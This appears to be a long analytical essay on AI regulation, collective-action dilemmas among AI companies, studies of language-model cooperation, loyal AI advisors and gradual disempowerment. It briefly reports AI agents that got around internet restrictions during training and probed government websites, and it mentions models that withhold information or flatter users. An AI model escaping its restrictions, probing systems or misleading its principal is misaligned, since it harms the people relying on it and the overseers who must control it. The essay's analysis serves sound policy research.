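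Restraint before a law exists could still be worthwhile if it makes the law more likely. In the ten-firm example, a firm that restrains itself alone for a year loses 6 if free rivals do it no harm. A universal rule that then brought it 12 a year for five years would be worth 60, so the year of restraint is worthwhile if it raises the chance of the rule by more than 10 percentage points. If each of the nine free rivals takes business worth 5 from the firm, the year of restraint costs 51 and has to raise the chance by more than 85 points. Hardly any gesture could raise it that much, so an advisor in such a market should look for one that costs the firm less.

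Anthropic seems to have looked for less burdensome measures too. It adopted a 14-day waiting period before a new frontier model may assist research on future models, roughly a sixth to a quarter of the wait Amodei asks Congress to require. A critic can fairly call this a small sacrifice, but it lets the company learn whether a wait is workable and show lawmakers how one operates, without taking on the full burden while its rivals are unconstrained.

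A voluntary delay also persuades people only if they can tell it from an ordinary one. HotAir quotes a commenter who thinks Anthropic missed its schedule and presented the result as moral restraint. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay, but outsiders can't tell from a six-week delay whether a company is being careful or is just late. OpenAI's September pause is ambiguous for another reason. The Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that had got around internet restrictions during training, and the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites. Either incident would have given OpenAI good reason to pause, whether or not it wanted a rule for everyone.

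Amodei also argues that restraint can benefit a company. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. To the extent that it works, safe practices attract staff and are less of a disadvantage than they look, and the industry needs fewer rules. Since he is asking for a law, he evidently doesn't think it works well enough for the largest risks. Practices that help with recruitment spread this way more easily than delays that help competitors.

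Altman's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators is a better example of one company following another. If both companies admit outside evaluators, neither puts itself at much of a disadvantage to the other. But Mowshowitz found that the companies were not giving evaluators the same access as employees, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. In early December, his newsletter *AI #197* described OpenAI's arrangement only as some form of embedded evaluation. The matching promises had no agreed definition of access and no penalty, so either company could do less than it had promised without breaking a clear term.

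Both companies kept competing during those weeks. The Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by early December. The companies had said they wanted to slow this work, not stop it. Like the broker, a company can keep competing and ask for a law that would slow it down without contradicting itself, but the request is less convincing to people who expect sincere believers to stop first. Those people would have a stronger case against a company that raced ahead and also opposed the law.

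### Applying the tests to the companies

A loyal advisor to one of these companies would first ask whether a universal rule would leave it better off. If all the American frontier companies waited 60 to 90 days, each would probably keep its place relative to the others, and would have more time to find faults that could ruin the company. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports OpenAI's similar argument that common standards would keep careful developers from being at a disadvantage. The main losses would be slower sales of new models and a smaller lead over China. A company that expected to pull far ahead of the others might lose more than it gained, but none of the three has publicly opposed a rule on those grounds.

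The tests for a self-serving rule give different results for different clauses. Anthropic already assesses the risks of internal use and gives evaluators access, so a law requiring these things would mostly burden companies that don't. The longer waiting period and the power to block training would restrict what Anthropic can do now. An advisor to a smaller competitor should therefore look more closely at the clauses on risk assessment and evaluator access.

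Amodei also rejected two protections that a company might be expected to request. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with a federal law to protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause carelessly. Both positions leave Anthropic with more legal risk.

By contrast, Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill in Congress that would have tightly limited when the government could block an AI model. Politico published the draft on 16 October. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could have suspended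 a model. The draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports.

Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of both parties had introduced in July. The draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves, and the companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the institute LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Under the enforcement condition, deterring a breach with a gain of 6 would take a penalty of 20 if careful auditors detected 30 per cent of breaches, but 60 if cheap auditors detected only 10 per cent.

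In Anthropic's defence, its thresholds for harm match those in California's AI laws, and TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the draft's contents sensible policies for Congress to act on. A modest bill may also have a better chance of passing. The company admitted that its wording on state laws was imprecise and promised to rewrite it. Six weeks later, Amodei asked in his principles for licensed testers and a power to block models before danger was imminent. He may have changed his mind, given in to the criticism, or asked for more in an essay than he expected to get in a bill.

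Another concern is the independence of outside evaluators. HotAir alleges that the organisations best able to audit AI companies have close financial and personal ties to Anthropic, its investors and its founders. Its conclusion that Anthropic would control them all goes far beyond its evidence. Still, a company would have reason to object to being audited by a competitor's friends, even if the audits were honest. Licensing auditors, publishing lists of their funders and barring them from inspecting companies with which they have ties would address most of this concern, and would place very little burden on an honest sponsor.

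Even well-qualified evaluators need something definite to check. Mowshowitz suspects that a determined company could evade any requirement for risk reports. He points out that Anthropic wrote one document to satisfy California's law and kept a separate policy for its own use. Amodei's fifth principle, which makes permission to train depend on particular safeguards, would be harder to satisfy with paperwork if the agency can measure those safeguards.

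### What the record leaves open

The companies' motives are harder to judge than their proposals. Support came from rivals with different market positions, including the three laboratories and Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, who said that "there is no path forward without regulation". One company is therefore unlikely to be using the law against the others, as critics suspected Philip Morris of doing in 2009. The pattern looks more like 1971, when all the cigarette companies accepted the same limit. It is consistent with a sincere wish to escape a race, but also with an established group's wish to keep newcomers out.

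The companies also have a political reason to ask for regulation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that the Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to address public anxiety about AI. A company that expects a law may prefer to help write it, as DuPont did when it faced American limits on CFCs. Amodei asked for binding rules in June, months before the vote, so the election result can't explain his first request, though it may have influenced the timing of later ones.

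VandeHei and Allen report that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. A chief executive who needs to keep these employees has a commercial reason to campaign for safety, and may also share their fears.

OpenAI's record is harder to interpret. Its leaders asked for limits on very powerful AI in 2023, but the company then lobbied against some of the Californian bills it later endorsed in 2026. General support for regulation imposes no duties on a company, but a specific bill does, so the lobbying is better evidence of what OpenAI was willing to accept at the time. Its change of position followed an attack by its own agents. The attack may have convinced its leaders that the danger was real, or that they needed to repair the company's reputation, and they would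 probably have published the same statement either way.

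## Whether AI advisors give this advice

Recognizing that a rule would help, recommending it and choosing it are separate abilities, and researchers have mostly tested how language models choose. A model might work out that a rule would leave the freight broker better off but never recommend it. It might also recommend the rule to the broker, then reject a similar one when playing a game for its own points.

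### Models that can join a group with penalties

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave language models the choice that Gürerk and colleagues had given people, between a group whose members could punish or reward one another and a group without sanctions. Contributions and sanctions worked as they had in the earlier experiment, but seven agents played for 15 rounds. Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if all contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed, including a second allowance of 20 tokens to spend on sanctions.

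| Player | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution (of 20) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (choice of group in the final rounds) | 92.9% | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 70.5% | 12.6 | 0.88 |
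| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 42.9% | 9.3 | 0.22 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 0.60 |

The last five rows show early OpenAI reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Most of them joined the group with sanctions less often than the conventional models did, and all of them contributed less, though o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort were each run only once. Joining did not guarantee cooperation, since o3-mini at medium effort joined every time but contributed little more than half its tokens.

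In one explanation, o1-mini noted that the group without sanctions had no way to enforce cooperation and that the others were unlikely to give more without a threat or an incentive, so it concluded that it should contribute nothing. This is sound advice on how to act in that group, and it contains most of the argument for a rule. But the explanation dealt only with o1-mini's contribution and didn't mention that it could move to the group with sanctions in the next round. The prompts hadn't given the agents a goal, so o1-mini wasn't being disloyal to anyone.

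The contrast between reasoning models and others has not lasted. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points, and newer models of both kinds nearly always defected when they played a game only once and had nothing to help them cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* compared 25 models and found that the developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than a model's size, generation or reasoning ability did. Anthropic's four frontier models cooperated 69 to 71.5 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's two newest small models 1.5 to 6.3 per cent. Yet Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the models that defected in Tewolde and colleagues' one-off games. A principal therefore can't infer from a model's cooperation in one set of games how it will play under other instructions, let alone what it will recommend.

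Penalties also help only if the members use them well. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), contributions fell furthest among the models that spent most on punishing others. Two of the eleven models never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change. This doesn't prove that punishment caused the fall, since agents may have punished more because contributions were already falling. But *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that adding a punishment stage slightly lowered contributions, and that agents who gave more were punished more. If the brokers used AI agents to enforce their rule, they would need to define a breach precisely rather than let the agents decide whom to punish.

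### Knowing which option pays

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that can identify the better option also choose it. Six players started with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reached 120 units, everybody kept what they had left; otherwise, everybody lost everything with probability p.

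A player who pays an equal share of the target keeps 20. If nobody pays, each player expects to keep 40(1 − p), which is 36 when p is 0.1 and 4 when p is 0.9. Reaching the target is therefore worthwhile for the group only if p is above one half.

In separate calls, the researchers asked the models which of these two plans paid more on average. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answer when the risk changed. But in the game they still contributed about 20 units at both low and high risk. A strong aversion to losing everything might explain this, but it can't explain why four of the five models also contributed when p was zero and the money helped nobody.

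The stated goal affected contributions. When a neutrally worded prompt added that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution at zero risk fell to 0.3 units, from about 21 under the original prompt. It still contributed about 20 units at a risk of 0.1. With the added goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed much less at low risk than at high risk.

For an advisor, the answers matter more than the play, because the broker makes the decision itself rather than advising someone else. The results are fairly encouraging about some models' ability to compare two outcomes already described to them, but the models didn't have to think of either plan.

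How the models play the game matters more if AI agents also carry out the commitment. Qwen3-235B usually contributed for nine rounds and skipped the tenth. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. A commitment that released all ten brokers as soon as one lapsed would be fragile in the same way.

### Writing a rule and voting for it

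The models in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment had to write rules as well as follow them. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the contracts they proposed made cooperating at least as good for each player as defecting, whatever the others did. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81 per cent did. The models did worse at writing contracts for a game in which one player has to trust another to share the returns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 83 per cent of the time, and the others between 50 and 67 per cent.

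In most of the games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and all the players accepted the winning contract even more often. The models' explanations of their decisions mostly referred to their own payoff and to what rational opponents would do. Recent models can evidently design a limit that also binds them and approve it for selfish reasons.

But the experiment asked the models for a contract. If a manager asks only whether to automate, the model would have to raise the idea of a contract unprompted.

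### An experiment on the advice itself

None of these studies tests the recommendation a loyal advisor would have to make, because their models play for themselves rather than advise a principal. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) is closer, because it treats models as a source of advice on how to judge other people's cooperation. It measures the norms that models apply and simulates a society that adopts them. Small differences between model versions and prompts changed how much people in the simulation cooperated in the long run. The study left open whether real users would follow such advice, and judging behaviour is a different task from recommending a rule.

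A task in *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of tests for language models, has some of the features needed to test whether models give this advice. Five players vote on a minimum contribution and on the strength of the sanctions, then decide how much to contribute. Researchers could adapt the task by having a model advise one of the voters.

Researchers could also use the ten-firm example. The model would advise one firm, whose manager asks whether to keep people in charge of certain decisions. In one version, the manager would mention only restraint and automation. In another, the manager would add the option of supporting a rule for all ten firms. In a third, the manager would ask what the firm should do about the problem, without listing any options. The researchers would also vary the firm's position and the rule's coverage, because the right advice depends on both.

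| The principal | Profit if it restrains itself alone | Profit under the rule | Loyal advice about the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical firm | −6 | 12 | Support it |
| A laggard, for which restraint costs only 3 | −1 | 17 | Support it |
| The leader, for which restraint costs 25 | −23 | −5 | Oppose it unless the others pay at least 5 |
| A typical firm that loses 5 to each free rival, under a rule that binds eight firms | −51 | −2 | Oppose it unless it covers more firms |

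In every row, the right advice on conduct is to automate for now. A model that recommended the rule in every row would be promoting it whether or not it helped the principal. Some principals would be 12 or 17 worse off if the model never recommended it. If a model recommended the rule to the typical firm only when the manager had listed it as an option, that would show that the model could evaluate a rule but didn't propose one unprompted. Researchers could then ask the same model which outcome pays more and have it play as the firm, to measure all three abilities on a single problem.

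The prompt's wording would also need to vary. In the experiment by Huynh and colleagues, one rewording cut Grok 4.20's average contribution from 35 units to about 21 but hardly affected the other models.

### Why an advisor might not mention the rule

The broker will usually ask about something narrower than the future of its industry, such as whether the system may approve next week's contracts. A model can answer this correctly without addressing rules at all.

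Human agents have a legal duty that covers part of the problem. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies the common law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, to AI systems. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of American agency law, an agent must make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts that the agent knows the principal would want, or that are material to the agent's duties. A consultant who noticed that a rule would be worth 12 to the broker should presumably mention it, even if the broker had asked only about contracts. An agent hired to answer emails probably has no such duty.

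Kolt warns that these duties are hard to apply to AI, partly because researchers can't yet reliably establish what an AI system knows. The broker can more simply give its advisor a standing instruction to report any rule that would leave the firm better off.

The law also forbids an agent to help the principal's competitors. It would still be a mistake for a cautious developer to train its models to avoid suggestions like the brokers' rule, which would bring each rival 12 as well, because the advisor makes the suggestion only to its principal, which can refuse it. The prohibition matters more once the advisor starts arranging an agreement. An agent may not use its principal's confidential information for somebody else, so the advisor shouldn't tell the other nine firms that the broker would settle for five signatures.

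A less obvious conflict of interest is that the advisor's developer may sell AI systems that could do the contract work, and a rule that keeps people in charge of contracts reduces demand for them. Kolt points out that profit-seeking companies build the most advanced agents, and that users may not notice the conflicts this creates. He discusses requiring AI agents to disclose such conflicts, and presuming an agent disloyal unless it can explain how its actions serve the user. The experiments above don't test whether models favour their developers' products. The broker could consult models from several developers, though all of those developers may profit from automation.

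Developers also generally want their models to be even-handed on political questions, including whether a proposed law should pass, so a model might list the arguments on both sides and decline to recommend anything. This would be reasonable if a voter asked whether the law was good for the country. But the broker wants to know whether the law would raise its own profits, and a model can answer that without taking a political side, much as an accountant can tell a client which of two tax plans would cost less. A model that avoided legislation altogether could still suggest an industry standard or a conditional commitment.

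Some principals won't want to hear this advice. Kolt notes that AI systems can already withhold information strategically and flatter their users. An AI advisor that could warn a manager about the automation plan he has just announced may praise it instead.

One participant in an online discussion of gradual disempowerment predicted that Claude would not suggest a pause to Anthropic's staff even if pausing were correct, and considered the reasons obvious. The prediction was untested, and it doesn't distinguish a pause by Anthropic alone from a pause by everyone. If Anthropic would lose its position by pausing alone and barely slow its rivals, a loyal advisor should recommend against it, so Claude's failure to suggest it would prove little. Claude could still recommend a limit that bound every developer, but Amodei already asks for common limits on the pace of progress, so that advice would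 largely repeat his public position. A harder test would be whether Claude told Amodei that Anthropic would gain from an indefinite pause covering every relevant country, if that were true, because he has called a full pause undesirable.

Greenblatt responds to such doubts by arguing that powerful people will want to know whether they are losing power. This is persuasive for warnings, because a chief executive who is about to lose control of his company has strong reason to want the truth. He has less reason to welcome a remedy that limits the company's growth. A warning may also not be enough even for people who believe it. Governments have had detailed scientific reports on climate change for decades, and they still struggle to agree on emissions cuts that enough of them will make.

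### When every firm has a loyal advisor

Even if these obstacles disappeared and loyal advisors told all ten firms to support the rule, each advisor could still look for something better for its principal. A firm that is exempt while the other nine are bound gets 18 instead of 12.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated how help for one person can harm another. A user and a bystander move around a grid towards their goals, and an assistant moves the boxes that stand in the way. The researchers trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions influence what happens next. Formally, it is

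E = I(A; S)

where A is the person's next few actions, S is the state that follows them, and I is their mutual information, meaning how much one reveals about the other. If boxes hem a bystander in so that the result is the same whatever it tries, its empowerment is zero.

Compared with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, the trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of the generated grids, depending on the conditions. Its objective left out the bystander, though it had no instruction to obstruct anyone. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm, and changing the objective could make a large difference even in the same layout.

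An advisor that seeks an exemption for one broker treats the other nine as bystanders. The simulated bystanders followed a fixed routine and had no assistant, but each of the nine brokers has an advisor that can also seek an exemption for its principal. Suppose that lobbying for an exemption costs 2 and always succeeds, and that exempt firms do not harm rivals still bound by the rule.

| | Nine rivals accept the rule | Nine rivals win exemptions |
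|---|---|---|
| The firm accepts the rule | 12 | −6 |
| The firm wins an exemption | 16 | −2 |

Lobbying leaves the firm 4 better off in either column, so an advisor that cares only about its principal recommends it. If all ten firms lobby, nothing remains of the rule and each firm has wasted 2. The firms have replaced one social dilemma with another, even though every advisor was loyal and gave correct advice.

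AI could make such a contest more likely by making lobbying cheaper. An exemption is worth 6 to a firm, so no firm would seek one if it cost 7. If AI systems that draft amendments and write to legislators cut the cost to 2, every firm would seek one.

Cheaper lobbying also helps the firms that want to block an exemption. An exemption costs each of the nine other firms 2. If objecting cost 3, no firm would do it alone, even though the nine together lose 18. If objecting cost 1 and a single objection were enough, each firm would have reason to object. In a market where every free rival takes 5 from each bound firm, the first exemption costs each of the others 7, and a second leaves the remaining eight worse off than with no rule. Firms there would have good reason to read every amendment closely. It is hard to predict whether AI will do more for the firms seeking exemptions or for those opposing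 them.

The advisors could reduce the temptation by drafting the rule with a clause that extends any exemption to all ten firms. A firm that spent 2 to win an exemption would then end at −2 instead of 12, so its loyal advisor would recommend against trying. The clause works only if the legislature can't easily remove it later. The clause would also prevent exemptions that make a rule easier to adopt, like the one the NHL gave to players who already had contracts.

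## When the rule-maker is under the same competitive pressure

The hockey players had a league that could require helmets and keep anyone who refused off the ice. The league had little reason to fear that spectators would leave for another league with bareheaded players. The ten brokers would turn to a government to make and enforce their rule. But governments have competitors too, and may give way to them just as a broker gives way to a faster rival.

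*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) predicts that decision-makers at every level will face pressure to reduce human involvement, and that those who resist will lose their positions to those who don't. A minister who insists that people approve every military order has to explain what happens if a neighbour's army reacts faster. If ten states face the same choice as the ten firms, each gains 6 by dropping its restraint, and no higher authority can reliably fine it. One participant in Greenblatt's online exchange applied the same reasoning to welfare, arguing that a country that spends heavily on incomes for people who no longer work may fall behind one that spends the money on power.

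States do have some advantages over brokers. They already spy on one another, and so few of them lead in AI that a treaty among two or three could bind most of the leading developers. Brokers could never do that with so few signatures. But these advantages only help if the governments still want the rule.

### Governments that can do without their citizens' work

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep a state working in their interests. People influence the state deliberately, mainly by voting, and they also influence it by being necessary, because states have needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think the second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud called liberal democracy a historical "aberration" that arose from states' need for educated, free citizens.

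According to the "resource curse" hypothesis, countries rich in natural resources such as oil tend to do worse on democracy, development and civil liberties. One explanation is that their governments get money from oil and so depend less on their citizens' work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend this idea to an "intelligence curse". Every industry could become like oil extraction, because anyone with enough capital could rent AI workers and produce wealth without employing people.

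Suppose a government collects 60 in taxes on wages and 10 in taxes on AI companies. A rule that keeps people in charge of important decisions would raise the wage taxes by 10 per cent and reduce the AI taxes by 20 per cent, so the government would gain 4. Some years later, wages bring in 10 and AI companies 60. The same rule would now cost the government 11, and the finance minister has a reason to oppose it even if nobody has lobbied him.

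Tax revenue may matter less than this suggests. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial. He puts more weight on people's ability to strike, rebel or not turn up for work if a government ignores them. Norway also remained a democracy after it found oil, but it still depended on Norwegians' work, so the example is less reassuring about an economy in which machines do nearly everything.

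Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on politics. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loop in which economic power shapes policy and public opinion, and the resulting policies let companies gain more economic power. Olson's account of lobbying suggests that the millions of people who would benefit from a rule that keeps people in charge will struggle to match the influence of the few AI suppliers it would hurt.

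Kulveit and colleagues also warn that using the state to correct the economy can shift the burden onto the state. If people lose their wages and live on government payments, they lose economic influence and depend more on political influence. Even if the payments are generous at first, people couldn't strike if a later government wanted to cut them.

### How long a limit on AI can last

Kulveit and colleagues nevertheless propose limits. They suggest a progressive tax on AI-generated revenue, with the money going to people, and rules that require human oversight of key decisions. They would also restrict AI systems' autonomy in some fields and their right to own assets or trade in markets, and encourage cultural norms that support human influence. They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

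In the ten-firm example, a good rule can lose its value over time. Restraint costs each firm 8 at first, and a universal rule leaves each of them 12 better off. As AI improves, the cost of doing without it rises. When restraint costs 15, a universal rule is worth only 5 to each firm, the minimum viable coalition has grown from five firms to eight, and a cheat gains 13 instead of 6. When restraint costs 20, the firms have nothing left to gain from the rule, and their loyal advisors should stop recommending it. The benefits of human control might grow too, which would delay this, but no firm can count on them growing as fast as the cost.

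Mowshowitz expects even earlier trouble with enforcement. A company could pay someone to put their name on decisions that an AI system makes. The drafter of the brokers' rule tried to prevent this by requiring an employee with the power and the time to refuse. But Mowshowitz objects that a person with both may still not understand the decision well enough to disagree, and may lose their job for slowing things down. He also thinks countries would find it much harder to coordinate on limiting the use of AI than on pausing its development. That seems right, since only a few companies train the most powerful models, but almost any office can use one.

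A stopgap is still useful if something better is ready by the time it fails. Krueger and Greenblatt disagree about how long that would take.

### Two teams and a month's delay

In their online exchange, Krueger proposed a model with two competing teams, each made up of people and AI systems. The people in each team decide whether to stay in charge for the next week, and the team with more power at the end of the week survives. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B gives the same instruction but adds that its people must be sure to stay in charge. Krueger predicted that team A would survive but its people would no longer be in charge.

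Greenblatt asked why both teams couldn't survive, and whether B would lose ground every week or only once. He preferred to imagine two AI companies at the start of a period of very rapid progress. Company A just wants the AI systems descended from its own to have power, while company B wants its people to control as many resources as possible. B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead. Greenblatt thinks that if researchers have already solved alignment, B loses almost nothing by keeping its people in charge, so it wins almost half the time.

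If alignment is still unsolved, B has to spend time on it. Greenblatt supposed that a month's delay might give B a 50 per cent chance of success. In a winner-takes-all race, B now wins only if its lead was more than one month, which covers two of the six months in the range. Its chance of winning with people still in control is

2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

This is a third of its chance when alignment was already solved.

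Greenblatt stopped there, but his figures can also give an estimate of what a binding rule would add. Suppose both companies have to spend the month on alignment, with the same odds of success. The delay no longer affects who is ahead, so each company wins half the time. The winner has a 1/2 chance of having solved alignment, and therefore of keeping control. Without the rule, the chance that the winner kept control was only 1/6, because nobody was in control if A won. B's own chance of winning and keeping control rises from 1/6 to 1/4.

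This rule lowers A's chance of winning from 4/6 to 1/2, so A would refuse to sign a conditional commitment. If an authority forced it to wait, it might do the alignment work badly. Greenblatt noted that coordination is possible in principle if the people at A do care about keeping control, though it might still fail.

Two companies that both care about control may or may not need a rule. Suppose a company that skips the month still has a 40 per cent chance of keeping control if it wins. Each company's chance of winning and keeping control is then as follows.

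| | The rival waits a month | The rival skips the month |
|---|---|---|
| The company waits | 25% | 17% |
| The company skips the month | 27% | 20% |

Skipping the month is better in either column, though both companies would prefer 25 per cent to 20. This is a social dilemma, but a slight change in the odds removes it. If a company that skipped the month had less than a one-in-three chance of keeping control, it would do better to wait whatever its rival did. An honest advisor could then persuade each company to wait without any rule, as Greenblatt hopes. The dilemma appears only when that chance is between 37.5 and 50 per cent, at least for companies that care only about staying in control. A company that also wants the profits or prestige of winning would be tempted to race at much worse odds.

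The effect of waiting also depends on how close the race is. If B could be anywhere from twelve months behind to twelve months ahead, it would still win 11 times in 24 after waiting a month. Its chance of winning and keeping control would be about 23 per cent, only slightly below the 25 per cent under a rule. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Greenblatt's narrow range probably fits them better.

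Greenblatt's main reply to Krueger is that a company has to make the extra effort for safety only once. After a successful month, its AI systems help keep themselves and their successors aligned, and the company competes on equal terms. Krueger expects the extra effort to continue. He thinks that even if a system is safe, showing this will take a lot of resources, and people who don't check will get ahead. He imagined an AI offering to build its owners a successor that would make them win but had only a 90 per cent chance of being aligned. If the owners accepted ten such offers in a row and the risks were independent, the chance that every successor was aligned would be about 35 per cent.

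If Greenblatt is right, a binding rule could be temporary, because it would only have to cover one dangerous transition. If Krueger is right, the rule has to last as long as the competition does, under governments that may need their citizens less each year. Neither has measured the cost, and both may be partly right, since a large initial cost could be followed by a small permanent one. Greenblatt also objects that a company that fails to align its AI has suffered an ordinary alignment failure, not gradual disempowerment, but the company's owners would have wanted the rule whichever it is called.

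### Smarter negotiators and harder bargains

When nobody can impose a rule on rivals, they have to agree on one themselves. Duvenaud is unsure whether loyal AI representatives would help enough. He told Greenblatt that the question was whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve "as everyone gets smarter together". His example is a group of small states in a literal arms race, each with a highly capable AI diplomat. The diplomats might end the race, but they might also compete to commit themselves first, or find other exotic strategies that prevent a settlement. The less sophisticated parties might refuse a complicated power-sharing agreement because they fear it would eventually leave them powerless.

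Such a refusal can be reasonable even if the agreement is fair. Suppose a small state would gain 12 from a fair treaty and lose 30 from a cleverly unfair one. If its diplomat can't tell them apart, the state should sign only if the chance that the treaty is unfair is below about 29 per cent. A large state that wants the signature may therefore do better to offer a short treaty that the other side can understand, even if a longer one would benefit both more.

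Duvenaud also compared people's future to that of monkeys who have human representatives. The monkeys live in a valuable forest next to a city, where people do all the important business. Their representatives are sincere, but they can't create as much wealth as people who work only for themselves, and they become a small constituency with little power. Companies and the government keep bidding for the forest or taxing it. Eventually even the monkeys with investments have to sell their land, and then go broke paying rent. Duvenaud admits that the story is complicated. Greenblatt would question the claim that the representatives earn less.

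Kulveit gives other reasons for doubt in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*. States and companies will have AI representatives too, and they can afford much better ones. A person who sues a large company today faces a better legal team, but a clever opponent can still outwit human lawyers. Kulveit would expect a cheap personal model to lose to a company's most expensive one. Even if the law gave everyone models of the same quality, a company's many AI systems could share information and work towards one goal, while those of a million citizens would have a million different goals.

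Kulveit's best guess is that representatives help somewhat, but that people also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. This conclusion is difficult for anyone who accepts the rest of the argument, because if states gradually stop needing their citizens, people will have to keep the state on their side with whatever influence they have left. He also says that nobody has a good theory of how negotiations between AI systems of unequal ability turn out, and that his group had to cut its experiments on this to almost nothing for lack of money.

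In the exchange with Greenblatt, Kulveit questioned whether powerful people are free to act on good advice. He thinks prime ministers and chief executives largely serve the institutions they lead and get power and status in return. He also imagined an AI advisor that tells a citizen that only massive government reform will prevent disempowerment, but then declines to help with anything that might destabilise the government, because government-aligned overseers are watching it.

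Duvenaud accepts part of Greenblatt's case, that AI systems loyal to one person or organisation will eventually start working on the problem for their principals. Their success will depend on the means available. Language models did well with contracts a computer enforced but often broke those nobody enforced, and rival states have nobody to enforce contracts between them.

### Using AI to verify and to bargain

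AI might supply some of the missing enforcement. Penalties for cheating are hard to increase between states, because the worst that most states can do to one another short of force is restrict trade. Suppose a state gains 6 by cheating and would lose 8 from trade restrictions if caught. Inspectors then have to catch at least 75 per cent of breaches to deter it, since 0.75 × 8 = 6. Human inspectors who catch 30 per cent would not deter it, but they would if AI tools helped them catch 80 per cent.

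An AI inspector might also be allowed into places that a foreign official can't enter. Governments refuse inspections partly because the inspectors would learn their secrets. Two states could in principle agree on a program that reads all of a ministry's records, reports only whether people made the decisions that the treaty reserves for them, and then deletes what it has read. Both states would have to trust the program and the computer that runs it, and know that the ministry had supplied its real records. A ministry could use AI to forge convincing records, so it is hard to say whether AI would help inspectors or forgers more.

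AI-assisted inspection seems more promising for limits on developing AI than for limits on delegating decisions to it. Training the most powerful models takes large data centres, which other countries can find and count. There is much less physical evidence of whether an official really decides a case or just signs what an AI system has written.

Kulveit and colleagues also want AI delegates that represent people faithfully and can keep up with the competition, along with better tools for forecasting, cooperation and bargaining. One forecasting tool they mention is the conditional prediction market, where people bet on what will happen if a certain event occurs. States could use one to estimate how many of their rivals would obey a treaty if it passed, the figure the Berkeley and Brown students misjudged when they voted on the tax.

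In bargaining, AI could find trades that human diplomats would miss. If a leading state would lose 5 under a universal rule and nine others would gain 12 each, it's easy to find a payment that would make the rule acceptable to the leading state. This is harder with hundreds of clauses that affect each state differently, and a capable program could search far more combinations than a conference could. But if the parties can't check the resulting bargain, they again face the problem of a small state that is afraid to sign a thousand clauses.

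### Asking while people still have leverage

People can insist on what they want from a government only while it needs them. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, argues for passing such legislation before governments lose all incentive to do so. Mowshowitz makes the same point about work, writing that the system has to keep people around to do it "for now" but won't have to later.

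The time available may be short compared with the time it takes to make rules. Mowshowitz cites the writer Benjamin Todd's estimate that the whole process could take five to ten years, and thinks the last realistic chance to stop it could pass before then. These estimates are guesses from early 2025. The Montreal Protocol was signed 13 years after the first scientific warning, and an advisor that expected a treaty to take even a decade could hardly tell its principal to wait and see.

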